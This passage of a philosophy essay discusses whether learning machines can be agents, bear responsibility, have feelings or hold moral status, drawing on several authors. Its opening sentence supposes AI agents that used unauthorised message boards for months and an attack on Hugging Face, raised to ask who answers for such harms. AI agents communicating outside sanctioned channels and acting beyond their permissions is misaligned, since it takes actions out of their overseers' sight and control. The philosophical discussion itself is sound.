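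On this view, whether or not anyone at OpenAI could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, responsibility for it would depend on whether the precautions were adequate given what people there knew or should have known, including that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

Tollon (2023) holds in *Artificial Systems* that we ascribe agency rather than discover it in the world, and that when we ascribe it, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. If he is right, we can't follow the usual order of argument, which is to establish first that a machine is an autonomous agent and then infer that it is responsible. But people can still discover whether the machine learned something, and from whom, and this can help them decide which person should answer for the result.

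### Learned control and felt experience

None of these accounts of agency requires consciousness, so a machine could control its behaviour through learning without feeling anything. Räz and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil leave consciousness out deliberately, and Briegel maintains in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* that even people needn't be conscious of their decision making to be free. The original projective simulation model has "emotional states", but these are only tags that record which links last led to a reward.

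Feelings might not be enough to make a machine responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä were willing to grant robots consciousness and emotions, but still thought that being engineered undermined the robots' responsibility. They also report Robert Sparrow's argument that it is difficult to hold robots responsible if they can't suffer, because we can hold someone responsible only if punishing them would make sense. On his view, the ability to suffer would remove one obstacle to responsibility, but it might not be enough.

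Moral status is different from agency. Something has moral status if it matters, for its own sake, how we treat it. If Räz is right, newborn babies aren't agents yet, but nobody would conclude that it is all right to hurt them. So even if a machine isn't an agent, it doesn't follow that we can treat it however we like.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that if artificial agents' actions were as authentic as ours, it might no longer be appropriate to treat them merely as instruments. They present this as a challenge for the future and don't argue for it in detail. Spiegel says artificial agents could be considered to have a moral status like that of infants and complex sentient animals, which have intentions but aren't moral agents. The comparison is incomplete because infants and those animals can also feel pain, which is an obvious reason to care how we treat them.

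Spiegel finds no evidence so far that an AI could develop a first-person perspective or anything equivalent to mental states. She adds that most philosophers reject the possibility, often without compelling arguments, and that it is unclear whether a system that could observe itself and share information widely within itself might have peculiar mental states of its own. Finding out that a machine had learned wouldn't settle whether it has mental states. The learning thermostat's ability to learn gives no reason to think it minds when the occupants reset it to 20 degrees and erase everything it has learned.
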